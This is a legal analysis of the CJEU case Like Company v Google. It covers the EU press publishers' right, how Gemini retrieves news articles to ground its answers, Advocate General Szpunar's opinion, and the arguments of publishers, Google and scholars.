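# The EU press publishers' right and Gemini's answers from news articles: the Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v Google

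## The dispute, the press publishers' right and how Gemini retrieves news

*Like Company v Google Ireland* (Case C-250/25) is the first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. Like Company, a Hungarian business that runs several news portals, is suing Google because its Gemini chatbot draws on the portals' articles when it answers users. The claim rests on the press publishers' right, which EU legislators created in 2019 so that news publishers could control how online services use their publications. This right is separate from journalists' copyright in their articles. Legislators had news aggregators and media monitoring services in mind when they created it. The Court has not yet ruled on how it applies to a chatbot that retrieves an article and then answers in different words.

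On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the Court (a member who proposes a solution before the judges decide), gave his opinion. According to the press release on it, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he would let chatbots repeat the facts in a news article. He would find infringement if the chatbot got round an effective barrier to reach the article, or if its answer reused the article's form of expression (its particular way of telling the story) so recognisably that the user no longer needed the original. The judges have not yet ruled and may disagree with him.

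The example Like Company gave the Hungarian court involves an article published on 21 July 2023 by one of its portals, balatonkornyeke.hu, which carries free articles about Lake Balaton. The article reported that the Hungarian singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake, which he said had been his dream for more than 20 years. An unknown user later asked Gemini for a Hungarian summary of the article. According to the opinion, as recounted in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Gemini's answer described a special 1,000-cubic-metre pool on the Tihany peninsula and gave its dimensions as 25 by 15 metres, with a depth of 5 metres. It also mentioned critics who feared that the dolphins would not adapt and that the building work would harm the environment. The article mentioned neither the pool nor the critics. Gemini's figures are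 also inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), Google attributes most of the answer to hallucination, a language model's tendency to generate plausible statements with no basis in its material. That makes the answer about the dolphins an odd test case, because hallucinated statements can't have been taken from Like Company, and what the two texts plainly share (a singer, a lake, some dolphins) is fact. Szpunar doubts that this answer infringes. But Like Company offered it only as an illustration of its complaint, which is that Google infringed its rights continuously from 13 June 2023 to 31 May 2024, first when the chatbot was called Bard and then when it became Gemini. The end date comes from the opinion; the 2025 summary gives 7 February 2024.

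Balatonkornyeke.hu has no paywall. Like Company depends on advertising revenue, which rises and falls with the number of visitors to each site, so it earns nothing from a reader who gets the story from Gemini and never clicks through. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, describes two complaints from press publishers in general. They object that chatbot providers take articles from their websites without permission or payment, and that the resulting summaries may replace the articles, reducing publishers' revenue and perhaps eventually making them unviable.

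Like Company confirmed at the hearing that it claims no copyright in the articles. It therefore does not have to show that the text is original or that the journalist's rights passed to it, as a publisher suing for copyright infringement would. But it has only the protection of the press publishers' right, which expires much sooner than copyright.

### How grounding works

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or fragment of a word. During training, its developer runs it on huge quantities of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network, until the predictions improve. The parameters contain no information about events after training. Without another source of information, a model asked about yesterday's news will at best decline to answer and at worst make something up.

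Grounding, also known as retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, deals with this by looking things up when the question comes in. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Gemini uses it to gather information from the web in real time so that its answers are more accurate and reliable, and for questions about current affairs it usually retrieves news articles. In outline the process goes like this:

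1. The user types a query. Software turns it into search terms, if the query needs outside material at all.
2. A search engine returns a list of pages that match. For Gemini this is Google Search.
3. The system obtains the text of one or more of those pages, either from the website itself or from a copy that the search engine already holds. A paywall matters at this point, and so does robots.txt, the file in which a website tells automated visitors which pages they may fetch.
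4. The system puts the text, or passages from it, into the model's context together with the user's question. The context is the text that the model works from while it generates a reply. The model's parameters stay as they were.
5. The model generates the answer, one word or fragment at a time, on the basis of everything in the context and everything it picked up in training.

The system can copy the article at two points. In steps 3 and 4 it makes technical copies that users never see. In step 5 the answer may repeat enough of the article to count as a copy itself. The system may therefore have copied the whole article even when its answer takes only facts from it, and much of the legal argument is about whether that hidden copy matters when the visible answer is harmless.

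Step 5 also explains how a summary can mention a pool when the article doesn't. The retrieved text makes some continuations much more likely than others, but the mechanism doesn't tie each statement in the answer to a statement on the page. If the retrieved text is short, or if the retrieval failed and the model had only the user's question, one would expect the model to invent details. Nobody seems to have established which of these happened with the dolphins. Szpunar writes in his table of contents that Gemini has "presumably" used Like Company's articles to answer queries, and the Hungarian court still has to find out whether it did.

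Training differs from grounding in ways that matter legally. It happens before any user asks a question, changes the model permanently, and draws on so much text that no single article is necessary to the result. Grounding leaves the model unchanged and uses an identifiable article to answer a specific question. The use of an article is also easier to prove with grounding. Eleonora Rosati pointed out in The IPKat's *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* that neither copyright nor the press publishers' right protects against independent creation, so a claimant must show that the answer derives from its text, which can be hard when outsiders do not know what a developer trained its model on. If a system fetched a particular page seconds before it answered, the provider's own records should settle the point, provided it kept them.

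The Hungarian court's account of the technology conflates training with grounding. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the reference, Gemini learned by "string searching" and is neither an information database nor a retrieval system, yet it collects data from the Google Search database and can display the content of a press publication on request. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* criticises this description and blames it for leading the court and some commentators to treat the case as one about training. The criticism seems right, because a user who names a website and asks for a summary of a particular article on it is asking for what grounding does, and everything Like Company complains of in the dolphin example can be described without mentioning training. Advocate General Szpunar regards the training questions as hypothetical.

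### What Article 15 gives a publisher

Article 15(1) of Directive 2019/790 requires member states to give publishers two rights over the online use of their press publications by information society service providers.

The right belongs to the publisher, which must be established in a member state. Article 2 of the directive defines a press publication as a collection composed mainly of journalistic texts. It must be an item within a periodical or regularly updated title, such as a newspaper or magazine, and its purpose must be to inform the public about news or other topics. A service provider must publish it on its own initiative and under its own editorial responsibility and control. Scientific journals are excluded. The right protects the collection, but it extends to use of a part, so copying a single article can fall under it.

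Publishers can enforce the right only against information society service providers. In EU law these are, roughly, businesses that provide a service online at the user's individual request, including services that are free to users because advertisers pay. Google is such a provider, but a person reading the news on a phone is not, and neither is a rival newspaper when it publishes in print.

The two rights in Article 15 come from an older copyright directive, Directive 2001/29. The reproduction right lets the publisher authorise or forbid copying, whether direct or indirect, temporary or permanent, by any means and in any form, in whole or in part. It could therefore cover even a copy that lasts a few seconds on a chatbot provider's computers. The making-available right lets the publisher authorise or forbid offering the material to the public so that people can access it from a place and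 at a time they choose. The ordinary case is putting a text on a website. It is much less clear whether the right also covers a chatbot that generates a fresh answer for one person at a time.

Both powers are exclusive, so the publisher can refuse permission as well as charge for it. The Court stressed this in May 2026 in a dispute between Meta and the Italian communications regulator. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *EU copyright law roundup* (2026), the judgment lets member states help publishers obtain fair remuneration, but not replace the exclusive right with a mere right to payment. Publishers may make permission conditional on payment, but a provider that does not use press publications owes nothing and need not negotiate. If answering from a news article counts as use, the publisher can therefore refuse or set a price. Otherwise, Article 15 gives it no claim.

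Szpunar returned to the scope of the press publishers' right on 19 November 2026, two weeks after his opinion on Gemini, in a case about Belgian legislation. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he considers that the right does not apply where publishers themselves put their publications on an online service. Where a provider reuses a publication that the publisher has already put online, he treats the reuse as a separate act covered by the exclusive right. Like Company needs this distinction because its articles were already free to read on its own site.

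The right expires two years after publication, counted from 1 January of the following year, so it lasts between two and three years. For the dolphin article, the two years ran from 1 January 2024 to the end of 2025, which was some ten months before Szpunar delivered his opinion. Like Company is therefore suing over past use of an article that Google could now use without regard to Article 15. The expiry hardly matters for most news, because a story loses its commercial value long before it loses protection. But when a chatbot answers from a newspaper's older archive, only copyright still applies.

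The directive leaves a fair amount free.

- Private or non-commercial uses by individual users. This protects the person who asked about the dolphins. It does not on its face protect the company whose service produced the answer.
- Hyperlinks. A chatbot can always link to an article, though the link does nothing to excuse the text around it.
- Individual words and very short extracts. The directive contains no word count. Recital 58 adds that the exclusion should not undermine the effectiveness of the right, which is hard to turn into a number.
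- Mere facts. This limit appears in recital 57 and not in Article 15 itself. Recitals are the introductory statements that courts use to interpret a directive.

The usual exceptions to copyright, such as quotation, also apply. So does the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the same directive, which allows copying of lawfully accessible material for automated analysis unless the rightholder has reserved that use. Rosati notes that Article 4 does not mention the making-available right. The exception can therefore cover a copy made while producing an answer, but not an answer that itself makes the article available to the public.

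The EU created the right for financial reasons. *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-797/23* (2025), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on the earlier Meta case, gives as background a drastic fall in publishers' revenues, which it links to changing reading habits, online press review services and competition from new digital channels. Before 2019, a publisher that wanted to license its articles to an aggregator, or to sue one, generally had to rely on its journalists' copyright and prove for each article that it had acquired the rights. The recitals describe such licensing and enforcement as complex and inefficient. Article 15 gives publishers their own right in recognition of what they spend on producing the publication, much as record and film producers have rights alongside those of composers and directors. Authors keep their copyright and are entitled to an appropriate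 share of what publishers earn from the new right.

Because the right rewards investment, Article 15 has no originality condition. Copyright protects a text only if it is the author's own intellectual creation, and a four-line report of a road accident may well not qualify. The press publishers' right still covers that report if it appears in a press publication and the use goes beyond a very short extract. But much of what a publisher spends on news goes on finding out facts, which anyone may repeat. According to the press release, Szpunar's position is that the right protects the investment in producing the publication without giving publishers a monopoly over the news itself. That leaves the form of expression to protect, and the directive gives little guidance on how much protectable expression a short, unoriginal news item contains.

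A directive binds member states and affects private companies only through national law. Hungary put the press publishers' right into its copyright act, and Like Company is suing under that act. The Hungarian court considers the national provisions essentially identical to the EU ones, so the Court of Justice's interpretation of Article 15 will apply to them more or less directly.

### The four questions and the procedure

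The referring court is the Budapest Környéki Törvényszék, the regional court for the area around Budapest. A national court that is unsure how to interpret EU law can pause its case and put questions to the Court of Justice. Like Company asked the court to do this, arguing that both sides needed to know how the law applied to a new technology before they fixed their positions, since they could not do so later. That may explain why the questions range so widely.

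The referring court sent four:

1. When a chatbot's answer displays text partly identical to a press publisher's web page, and long enough for Article 15 to protect it, is that a communication to the public? If so, does it matter that the chatbot merely predicts the next word from patterns?
2. Is training such a chatbot an act of reproduction?
3. If it is, does the text and data mining exception cover the copying of lawfully accessible works?
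4. When a user gives the chatbot an instruction that matches or refers to the text of a press publication, and the answer displays some or all of that publication, is this reproduction by the provider of the chatbot?

Questions 1 and 4 are about Gemini's answers, and questions 2 and 3 are about its training. Question 4 is also about who does the copying, since Google could say that the user asked for it.

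Rosati observed soon after the reference that the Hungarian court had worded question 1 as if the material had already been found to be protected, although in journalism the boundary between protected text and mere facts is often in dispute. That is a large assumption for the dolphin answer, most of which matches nothing in the article. The four questions also don't mention the copy that grounding makes when it fetches a page. Question 2 deals with copying in training, and question 4 with copying in the answer. One of Szpunar's two routes to infringement depends on how the chatbot obtained the article, so he had to read that issue into the questions.

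The referring court made its reference on 10 March 2025, and the Court of Justice received it on 3 April. The hearing took place on 10 March 2026. According to Hengeler Mueller, the law firm that represents Google, the two parties, the European Commission and several member states presented arguments. Courthouse News reported that a lawyer for Like Company told the judges, "We are deciding the future of quality journalism." Szpunar was due to deliver his opinion on 3 September but delivered it on 3 November. It runs to 240 points and 243 footnotes, which he acknowledges is far longer than usual. It is long partly because he addresses the training questions even though he advises the Court not to answer them, and he warns that some of what he writes there is provisional.

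An Advocate General acts independently of the parties and the judges. The Court often follows the Advocate General's opinion but has no duty to, and it can reach the same result by different reasoning. Because this test depends so much on its wording, the reasoning could matter as much as the result. The judges have begun deliberating, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, still listed the case as under deliberation in late November 2026. When the reference arrived, Rosati expected a judgment in 2027, or late 2026 at the earliest.

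After the Court of Justice interprets EU law, the dispute will return to the referring court, which must apply that interpretation to the evidence and decide the case. The referring court will need to establish whether and how Gemini retrieved Like Company's articles during the period of the claim. It will also have to compare Gemini's answers with the articles, and Like Company cannot prove a continuous infringement with only the answer about dolphins. The Court of Justice's ruling will also bind other national courts that face a similar problem. Hungarian courts have since referred two more cases on generative AI, C-806/26 and C-829/26.

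## The Advocate General's reading of Article 15

Szpunar first defends the Hungarian court's reference against the European Commission, which wanted the Court to reject all of it. He then explains why the Court should not answer questions 2 and 3, on training, before turning to questions 1 and 4, on Gemini's answers. On those, he considers first whether Article 15 can apply to grounding and then when a provider infringes it. His finding that grounding is an "online use" of an article concerns only whether Article 15 can apply, so it is not a finding that Google infringed it.

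### Admissibility

The Court of Justice does not answer questions that have no bearing on a real dispute, and it can reject a reference that gives too little information about the facts. The Commission argued that the Court should reject this reference entirely. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026), which summarises points 26 to 35 of the opinion, the Hungarian court did not sufficiently explain why Like Company counts as a press publisher, and it described the technology imprecisely. Szpunar accepts both criticisms but thinks that Article 15 could apply and that the Court knows enough to give a useful answer. References depend on cooperation between national courts and the Court of Justice, and he takes that cooperation to include guiding a court "which is evidently lost in the AI landscape" (point 35).

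Szpunar leaves it to the Hungarian court to verify that balatonkornyeke.hu meets the directive's definition of a press publication. If it does not, Like Company loses regardless of what the Court of Justice decides about chatbots, because it has not also made a copyright claim.

For questions 1 and 4, Szpunar also has to show that an answer could matter to the dispute. The headings in this part of his opinion give four reasons: Gemini has presumably used Like Company's articles, EU law can regulate the matter despite its territorial limits, grounding is an online use, and the use is "not manifestly free". These conditions are easy to meet and show only that the questions deserve an answer, so Google can still win on the facts.

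### Why grounding is an online use and training is not

Article 15(1) covers only the "online use" of press publications by information society service providers. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright academics, commented on the case before Szpunar did and treated those words as defining the scope of the right. If they did not cover grounding, Like Company would have no claim.

Szpunar classifies grounding as "online use" but excludes training. Grounding is easier to classify because it happens while an online service is answering a user. Training is harder to exclude because developers also collect much of their training text from the web, so "online use" can't simply mean that the provider obtained the article online. The distinction presumably depends on whether the provider uses the article to serve someone who is using the service at that moment.

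The text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the directive creates a difficulty for this view. The exception, which Szpunar quotes at point 8, applies expressly to the rights in Article 15(1). Legislators would have had no reason to exempt mining from the press publishers' right if it could never infringe that right, and Szpunar himself thinks the exception covers training. The two provisions would be consistent if some mining were an online use and some weren't. For example, a media monitoring service that scans the morning's articles and sends its clients the results might be making an online use, while a developer training a model might not. But the words "online use" aren't enough to establish that distinction, so it needs further argument.

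His other reason for setting the training questions aside does not have this problem. Nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles, so answering them would not help to decide the dispute even if training were an online use.

Territoriality raises a different problem, because copyright and related rights restrict only what people do in the territory where the rights apply, and a chatbot's computers may be on another continent. Szpunar concludes that Article 15(1) can legitimately govern this dispute. His proposed ruling on the making-available right refers to the EU territory concerned, which makes sense for a chatbot's answer that a user reads in Hungary. It is less clear how territoriality applies to a copy that the system makes while fetching an article, since that copy may never exist on a computer in the EU. If a chatbot got past a Hungarian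 paywall and then reported only facts, a court might have to determine where the copying took place. Training outside the EU is a harder problem still, and Szpunar discusses it separately.

The remaining exclusions are those in Article 15 itself, and none of them clearly settles the case. The exclusion for very short extracts comes closest, but an answer of several paragraphs does not clearly qualify. A use that is "not manifestly free" may still prove to be free on closer examination.

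### From protecting investment to protecting expression

Once Article 15 applies, Szpunar bases the right's limits on its purpose. He reasons that it protects investment but creates no monopoly on the news, and concludes that it covers only a publication's form of expression.

On his reading, a chatbot may report whatever an article reports, even if the article was its only source. But Rijo reports that Szpunar does not accept paraphrase as an automatic defence for the provider. A close retelling can give the reader what the publisher paid to produce without repeating a single sentence. On the second part of question 1, Kluwer Copyright Blog reports that he concludes that the right can apply even though a chatbot generates text by prediction.

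The aim of protecting publishers' investment also helps to explain why his test for answers is whether the reader still needs the original. A publisher can't recover its costs from readers who get what is effectively the article from Gemini.

But protecting investment would not by itself leave facts free to use. A newspaper may spend months and a lot of money establishing a fact that a chatbot can repeat in one sentence. If the law protected whatever the publisher had paid for, that sentence would clearly infringe. Facts stay free because Szpunar also refuses to grant publishers a monopoly, so he can't treat the loss of a reader as sufficient for infringement. Somebody who only wants to know what Kozsó is planning may be satisfied with "he wants to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton" and never visit the site. On Szpunar's reading, Like Company has no claim for that lost visit.

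The Advocate General says something similar about training. In a critique titled *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the competition law scholar Schrepel (2026) cites point 130 for the proposition that copyright does not protect against competition as such.

### Two routes to infringement

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whether grounding falls within the reproduction right depends on how the chatbot accessed the article and how its answer uses it. Szpunar requires a publisher to prove only one of these two factors. Schrepel describes the proposal using "either" and "or", and the structure of the opinion fits this reading. Szpunar examines the technical copies made during retrieval under one heading, and under another he asks whether the answer "constitutes, in itself, a reproduction".

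The possible outcomes under the reproduction right are as follows.

| | The answer only reports facts | The answer recognisably retells the article, so that the user no longer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot accessed the article lawfully | No infringement | Infringement |
| The chatbot accessed the article unlawfully | Infringement | Infringement |

The bottom left is the most surprising case, because a provider can infringe through the way its chatbot reached the article, even if the user reads only facts, which nobody owns. Getting round a paywall is the standard example. Szpunar also includes getting round measures that restrict only scraping (the automated extraction of a page), so a publisher can leave an article open to human readers and closed to bots. The words "in particular" before the reference to circumvention suggest that there may be other kinds of unlawful access. The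 top left covers factual answers from an open website, and the dolphin answer probably belongs there, apart from the details that Gemini made up. Szpunar rejects Google's argument that a publisher with an open website has implicitly agreed to this kind of use, but that helps a publisher only if Google did something that required consent.

Szpunar would generally find the making-available right infringed only if the article's form of expression is systematically recognisable in answers to related queries (points 210 to 216). A single close retelling could therefore infringe the reproduction right without making the article available to the public.

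For either right, the publisher must also show that the act is attributable to the provider. Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such acts are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. In his brief guidance for the Hungarian court, he says Google seems to have put appropriate measures in place (point 238). Even with a much better example than the dolphin one, Like Company would still have to argue about Google's safeguards.

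Lawful access also matters in his view of training, which is partly provisional. He accepts that training copies protected works but considers that the text and data mining exception generally permits this. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), developers must not bypass technical protection or use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, and they must respect a rightholder's machine-readable opt-out. The opt-out can be expressed in robots.txt, or in terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. Szpunar also thinks the three-step test does not require reading the exception more narrowly. Under that test, an exception may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably prejudice rightholders. This part of his view looks the most open to challenge, because he accepts that a market for training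 licences already exists (point 122) and that free training would reduce licensing revenue (point 135), though he also points to the considerable transaction costs of individual licences (point 137).

### The earlier case of Meta v AGCOM

Szpunar had already interpreted Article 15 in July 2025, with a rather different emphasis. The case concerned an Italian law that requires online services to negotiate payment with publishers whose publications they use. If the two sides can't agree, the communications regulator, AGCOM, sets the amount. Meta challenged AGCOM's criteria, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the system was compatible with EU law.

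According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of his opinion in that case, Szpunar found that the publishers' rights "do not have the general nature of copyright or other related rights". In his view, their purpose was to set the conditions on which online services actually use press publications and to give publishers a fair share of the resulting revenue, not merely to let publishers oppose unpaid use, which could have hurt them more than the platforms.

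By November 2026 Szpunar was calling the same right "copyright-related" (point 2) and analysing it much like copyright. He asks whether anybody has copied the article or made it available to the public, and whether the publisher agreed. The two opinions don't contradict each other outright, because the answer he proposed in 2025 already required national law to let publishers refuse permission or grant it for free. That answer, which the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces in *CJEU Case C-797/23 / Opinion* (2025), also ruled out any payment unrelated to actual or intended use.

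For chatbots, though, the two accounts of the right's purpose lead to different results. If the right exists to give publishers a share of what online services earn from their articles, it is hard to see why Google should pay nothing when Gemini fetches an article and builds a useful answer from its facts. If the right protects only the investment embodied in a publication's form of expression, one would expect Google to pay nothing.

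The Court of Justice (CJEU) gave its judgment on 12 May 2026. Di Giorgi (2026), in *Meta v. AGCOM*, a summary written from within the Italian regulator, notes that it was the Court's first interpretation of Article 15. The Court largely upheld the Italian approach, subject to checks by the Italian court, but it described the right in conventional terms. Rosati (2026), in *Italian transposition of press publishers’ right may be compatible with EU law*, quotes the Court's reference in paragraph 62 to "exclusive rights of a preventive nature". This wording is closer to Szpunar's position in 2026 than to the 2025 press release.

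The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23* (2026) also supports the purpose Szpunar now gives the right. According to the Court, one of the directive's objectives is to let publishers recoup the investments needed to produce their publications. The Court sought a fair balance between the providers' freedom to conduct a business on one side and intellectual property and the freedom and pluralism of the media on the other. Szpunar defends his answer in the Gemini case in the same way.

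The judgment ties payment to use, but the Court also requires the payment to be consideration for permission to reproduce a publication or make it available to the public. On Szpunar's reading, a chatbot that lawfully retrieves an article and reports only its facts needs no such permission. Its provider would then presumably owe the publisher nothing, even under a system like Italy's and even though Szpunar classifies grounding as an online use.

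Meta's challenge concerned the rules on negotiation and payment, so the judgment does not draw Szpunar's line between facts and expression. Nor does it decide how closely an answer may follow an article, or whether it matters that the reader no longer needs the original. It therefore supports his starting point but does not directly support the test he builds on it. Rosati also reports that the Court treats Article 15(1) as full harmonisation, so member states can't define the two rights in their own way. If the Court adopts Szpunar's test, a national parliament that thinks it lets chatbots use too much could not simply extend the right to facts.

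### The proposed answer and the claim of fair balance

Szpunar's proposed answer to questions 1 and 4, at point 240, covers both rights and keeps the two routes as alternatives. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, the condition for making available is that the original is systematically recognisable in answers to related queries, to such an extent that users can dispense "entirely" with accessing it. If "entirely" applied literally, a publisher would find this condition hard to meet, because even a very close summary usually leaves something out.

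Szpunar claims, partly on economic grounds, that this interpretation strikes a fair balance between the rights and interests at stake. Schrepel cites point 233 for the suggestion that chatbot answers may complement the press instead of replacing it, and point 234 for the view that chatbots which circumvent access restrictions threaten publishers and add little value. At point 235, Szpunar says that his interpretation leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position" because they can block scraping and sue over recognisable answers, and because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news accurately.

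These are claims about a market, and more than half of the market premises Schrepel identified in the opinion cite no source. The claim about bargaining is also in tension with *Meta v AGCOM*, where the CJEU found that publishers negotiate from a weaker position than online services because only the services have the information needed to value the use of an article.

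## What publishers, Google and copyright scholars argue

Szpunar's proposal gives neither party what it asked for. Like Company wants publishers to control the use of anything longer than a headline, while Google says Gemini's answers neither reproduce news articles nor make them available to the public. Several copyright scholars worried instead that the judges would say too much about a technology that the Hungarian court had described badly.

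The parties argued the case in Luxembourg on 10 March 2026 before the Grand Chamber, a panel of 15 judges that the Court convenes for important cases, according to Courthouse News' *News publisher rails against lack of compensation for Google AI overviews*. Octavia Spineanu-Matei is the rapporteur, the judge who prepares the draft judgment. Lawyers for the European Commission, which wanted the Court to reject the reference, asked the judges to treat a model's training separately from its output. They said that detecting patterns across a large body of text isn't in itself reproduction, though the legal assessment depends on how the system works in practice.

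### The publishers

Gyula Rátz, a lawyer for Like Company, asked the judges whether publishers' rights have any practical force once an AI tool answers users directly instead of sending them to the source. According to Courthouse News, he told them the case would decide whether publishers are paid fairly now that AI uses their work. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, Like Company complained at the hearing about Google Search, AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as Gemini. AI Overviews are generated summaries at the top of search results, and AI Mode is a conversational version of the search engine. A publisher may group these services together because each can reduce visits to its site in the same way. However, Google launched AI Mode in 2025, and the period covered by Like Company's claim ends in May 2024.

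According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the company's written case, Like Company argues mainly from the purpose of Article 15. It says that if an online service can display more than a reference to a publisher's article without paying, the publisher loses income and the provision achieves nothing. Like Company therefore reads the exclusion for individual words and very short extracts so narrowly that a service may use at most the title without consent.

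Like Company also objects to measuring an extract against the length of the article, because that would harm publishers of longer texts. The objection is reasonable. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, Frosio and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of the dolphin article as 579 words. Five per cent of that is about 29 words, which would reveal very little. Five per cent of a 4,000-word investigation is 200 words, which could easily contain all the main findings.

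The argument from purpose applies whether or not Gemini repeats the publisher's sentences. A reader who has already got the story from the chatbot has no more reason to open the article if every word was changed, and the publisher loses the same advertising income. If Article 15 exists to prevent that loss, it would be strange for a provider to avoid it by rewording, which a language model can do easily. Szpunar partly accepts this argument, since he does not treat paraphrase as an automatic defence.

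Like Company says it allowed search engines to display its content and agreed to nothing further. It adds that there is no basis for speaking of consent, because Google paid no compensation. It thinks it doesn't matter whether Google shows the content on a results page or in a chat window. It also told the judges that where a model is trained should not matter, because technology companies could otherwise avoid EU law by moving their servers abroad.

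The legal scholar Philipp Hacker reached conclusions close to the publishers' in *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). He argues that a chatbot infringes when it displays more than a very short extract of protected press content, and that the provider is responsible because its system delivers the content. He considers the effect of the act decisive, so the fact that Gemini works by prediction doesn't help Google. He also argues that the text and data mining exception doesn't cover a chatbot's answers.

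Hacker's account of the facts is less convincing. He writes that Gemini reproduced "substantial portions" of the dolphin article, but most of Gemini's answer does not appear in the article. His argument mainly concerns answers that display the publisher's text, so it is less useful for answers that thoroughly rewrite it. He also doesn't think the case can solve the publishers' financial problem. He accepts that the exception covers training, which leaves creators unpaid unless they have a contract, and he would prefer legislators to introduce a royalty or a levy on AI providers.

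The trade associations talk more about Google's power than about the meaning of "extract". Before the opinion, the European Publishers Council complained that AI Overviews "increasingly substitute for original journalism rather than directing users to it". It said that publishers lose traffic and that the market for licences weakens, presumably because nobody wants to pay for material that Google uses for free. Angela Mills Wade, the council's executive director, said that publishers do not oppose AI but want agreed terms, payment and the ability to refuse without losing access to Google Search.

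The council has also sought this outside Article 15. MLex's *Google’s AI services draw antitrust complaint from European publishers* reports that the council filed a formal antitrust complaint against Google over AI Overviews and AI Mode. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reports that the wider dispute between publishers and platforms has also led to complaints to national regulators. The council has objected to Meta's new commercial terms too, which it says will let Meta scrape news sites and train AI products on the content.

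The council returned to the subject after Szpunar delivered his opinion. Kitson (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, quotes Mills Wade as saying, "Publishers should not have to choose between search visibility and protecting their rights." She asked for a distinction between letting a search engine index an article and authorising AI answers that replace it. Her objection challenges the opinion's reliance on publishers' ability to block scraping. If blocking Gemini also makes a site harder to find in Google Search, many publishers won't block it, whatever the Court says about their rights.

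The publishers' argument from lost readers is persuasive as a reason for having Article 15, but much less so as a way to set its limits. A rival news site that reports Kozsó's plan also takes readers from balatonkornyeke.hu, and nobody suggests that it has to pay for the fact. Like Company's rule about titles doesn't settle those limits either. It would let Gemini repeat the dolphin article's headline, which contains the main news, but would apparently stop it from adding that the singer has had the dream for more than 20 years, which is also just a fact. In the Court's summary of its pleadings, Like Company does not explain how to separate an article's facts from its expression.

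### Google

At the hearing, Courthouse News reports, Google's lawyer Zoltán Szür said that the model learns linguistic patterns and can then "construct new text by predicting the next word". His colleague Albrecht Conrad, a partner at Hengeler Mueller (2026), argued that if a system composes text from probabilities, its output may happen to match something that already exists, and "statistically, it's something you cannot exclude". On this argument, a match would not prove that Gemini had retrieved or copied the article.

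Spineanu-Matei then asked whether Google acknowledged "the risk of textual memorization" regardless of a chatbot's intended purpose. Memorisation happens when a model retains a passage from its training text closely enough to repeat it. Conrad acknowledged that nobody can completely rule this out with a statistical system. But he said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles in this case, and repeated that it generates answers from learned patterns instead of retrieving stored passages.

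The judge's question was a good one, because a long identical passage almost certainly has a common source, even though two writers may hit on the same short phrase by accident. That source could be the model's training text, as the judge suggested, or a page that the system fetched a moment earlier. In the second case, Conrad's answer doesn't help Google, because a model can repeat an article from its context without having memorised it. Google acknowledges that Gemini collects data from the Google Search database, according to the summary of Google's pleadings by the Court of Justice of the European Union.

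The dolphin article was probably not in Gemini's training data. Bonadio and colleagues, six academics whose paper Google funded, state that the training data of Gemini 1.0 ended in February 2023, five months before the article appeared, and conclude that its developers cannot have copied the article for training. This is a strong answer to Like Company's complaint about training, at least for that article. It also rules out memorisation as an explanation for any resemblance between the article and Gemini's answer, and the six academics take retrieval as their main hypothesis.

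On the published evidence, Gemini may never have opened the article's page, a possibility more favourable to Google. Like Company argues that the answer shows the chatbot "knew" the article, but everything the answer plainly shares with it was already in the user's question.

Google's arguments about the content of the answer are stronger than its arguments about probability. If the answer consists of a few facts and a lot of hallucination, as Google says, Like Company has little to complain of in the dolphin example. But this defence is awkward for Google to rely on in general, because it would be weaker if Gemini gave an accurate and detailed summary.

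Bonadio and colleagues write that the same answer accurately summarised the article's key information, which is hard to reconcile with Google's pleadings or with the pool. They also write that Like Company itself entered the question to test the system, while Szpunar refers to an unknown user. If it was a test, the publisher lost no reader to the answer, although the case concerns a much longer period of alleged use.

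Google has several further defences in case the Court finds that an answer does use the article.

- The answer falls within the exclusion for individual words and very short extracts.
- It reaches no "new public", since everyone on the internet could already read the original.
- If Gemini makes copies, the exceptions for temporary copying and for text and data mining cover them.
- Google did not train the chatbot in Hungary or on Hungarian hardware, so Hungarian law does not apply to the training.

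It also argued that publishers who leave their pages open implicitly consent to this use, which Szpunar rejected.

Google accepts that Article 15 is meant to compensate publishers for their investments, but its broadest argument is that the provision must also leave room for users' freedom of expression and information. It says that having to consider a publisher's investment for every extract would conflict with the principle that a provider need not check the pages its search results link to. The point about users is serious, because many people now ask a chatbot for the news before they look at a newspaper. The point about checking pages fits a list of links better than it fits Gemini, because a search engine does not write the pages it links to, whereas Gemini generates its answer with the page's text in its context.

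Google also describes Gemini as a creative tool and says that it can display a modified version of an article if the user has supplied the original. It is then fair to ask whether the user did the copying. The person who asked about the dolphins, however, supplied a topic and the name of a website. Bonadio and colleagues go further than Google and hold users responsible for outputs generally. They also conclude that summaries fall outside Article 15(1) if they paraphrase content within very short extracts. A summary of several paragraphs may well not meet that condition. Despite their legal conclusions, they write that content creators "must receive adequate remuneration in the GenAI era" and support the search for new ways to pay them.

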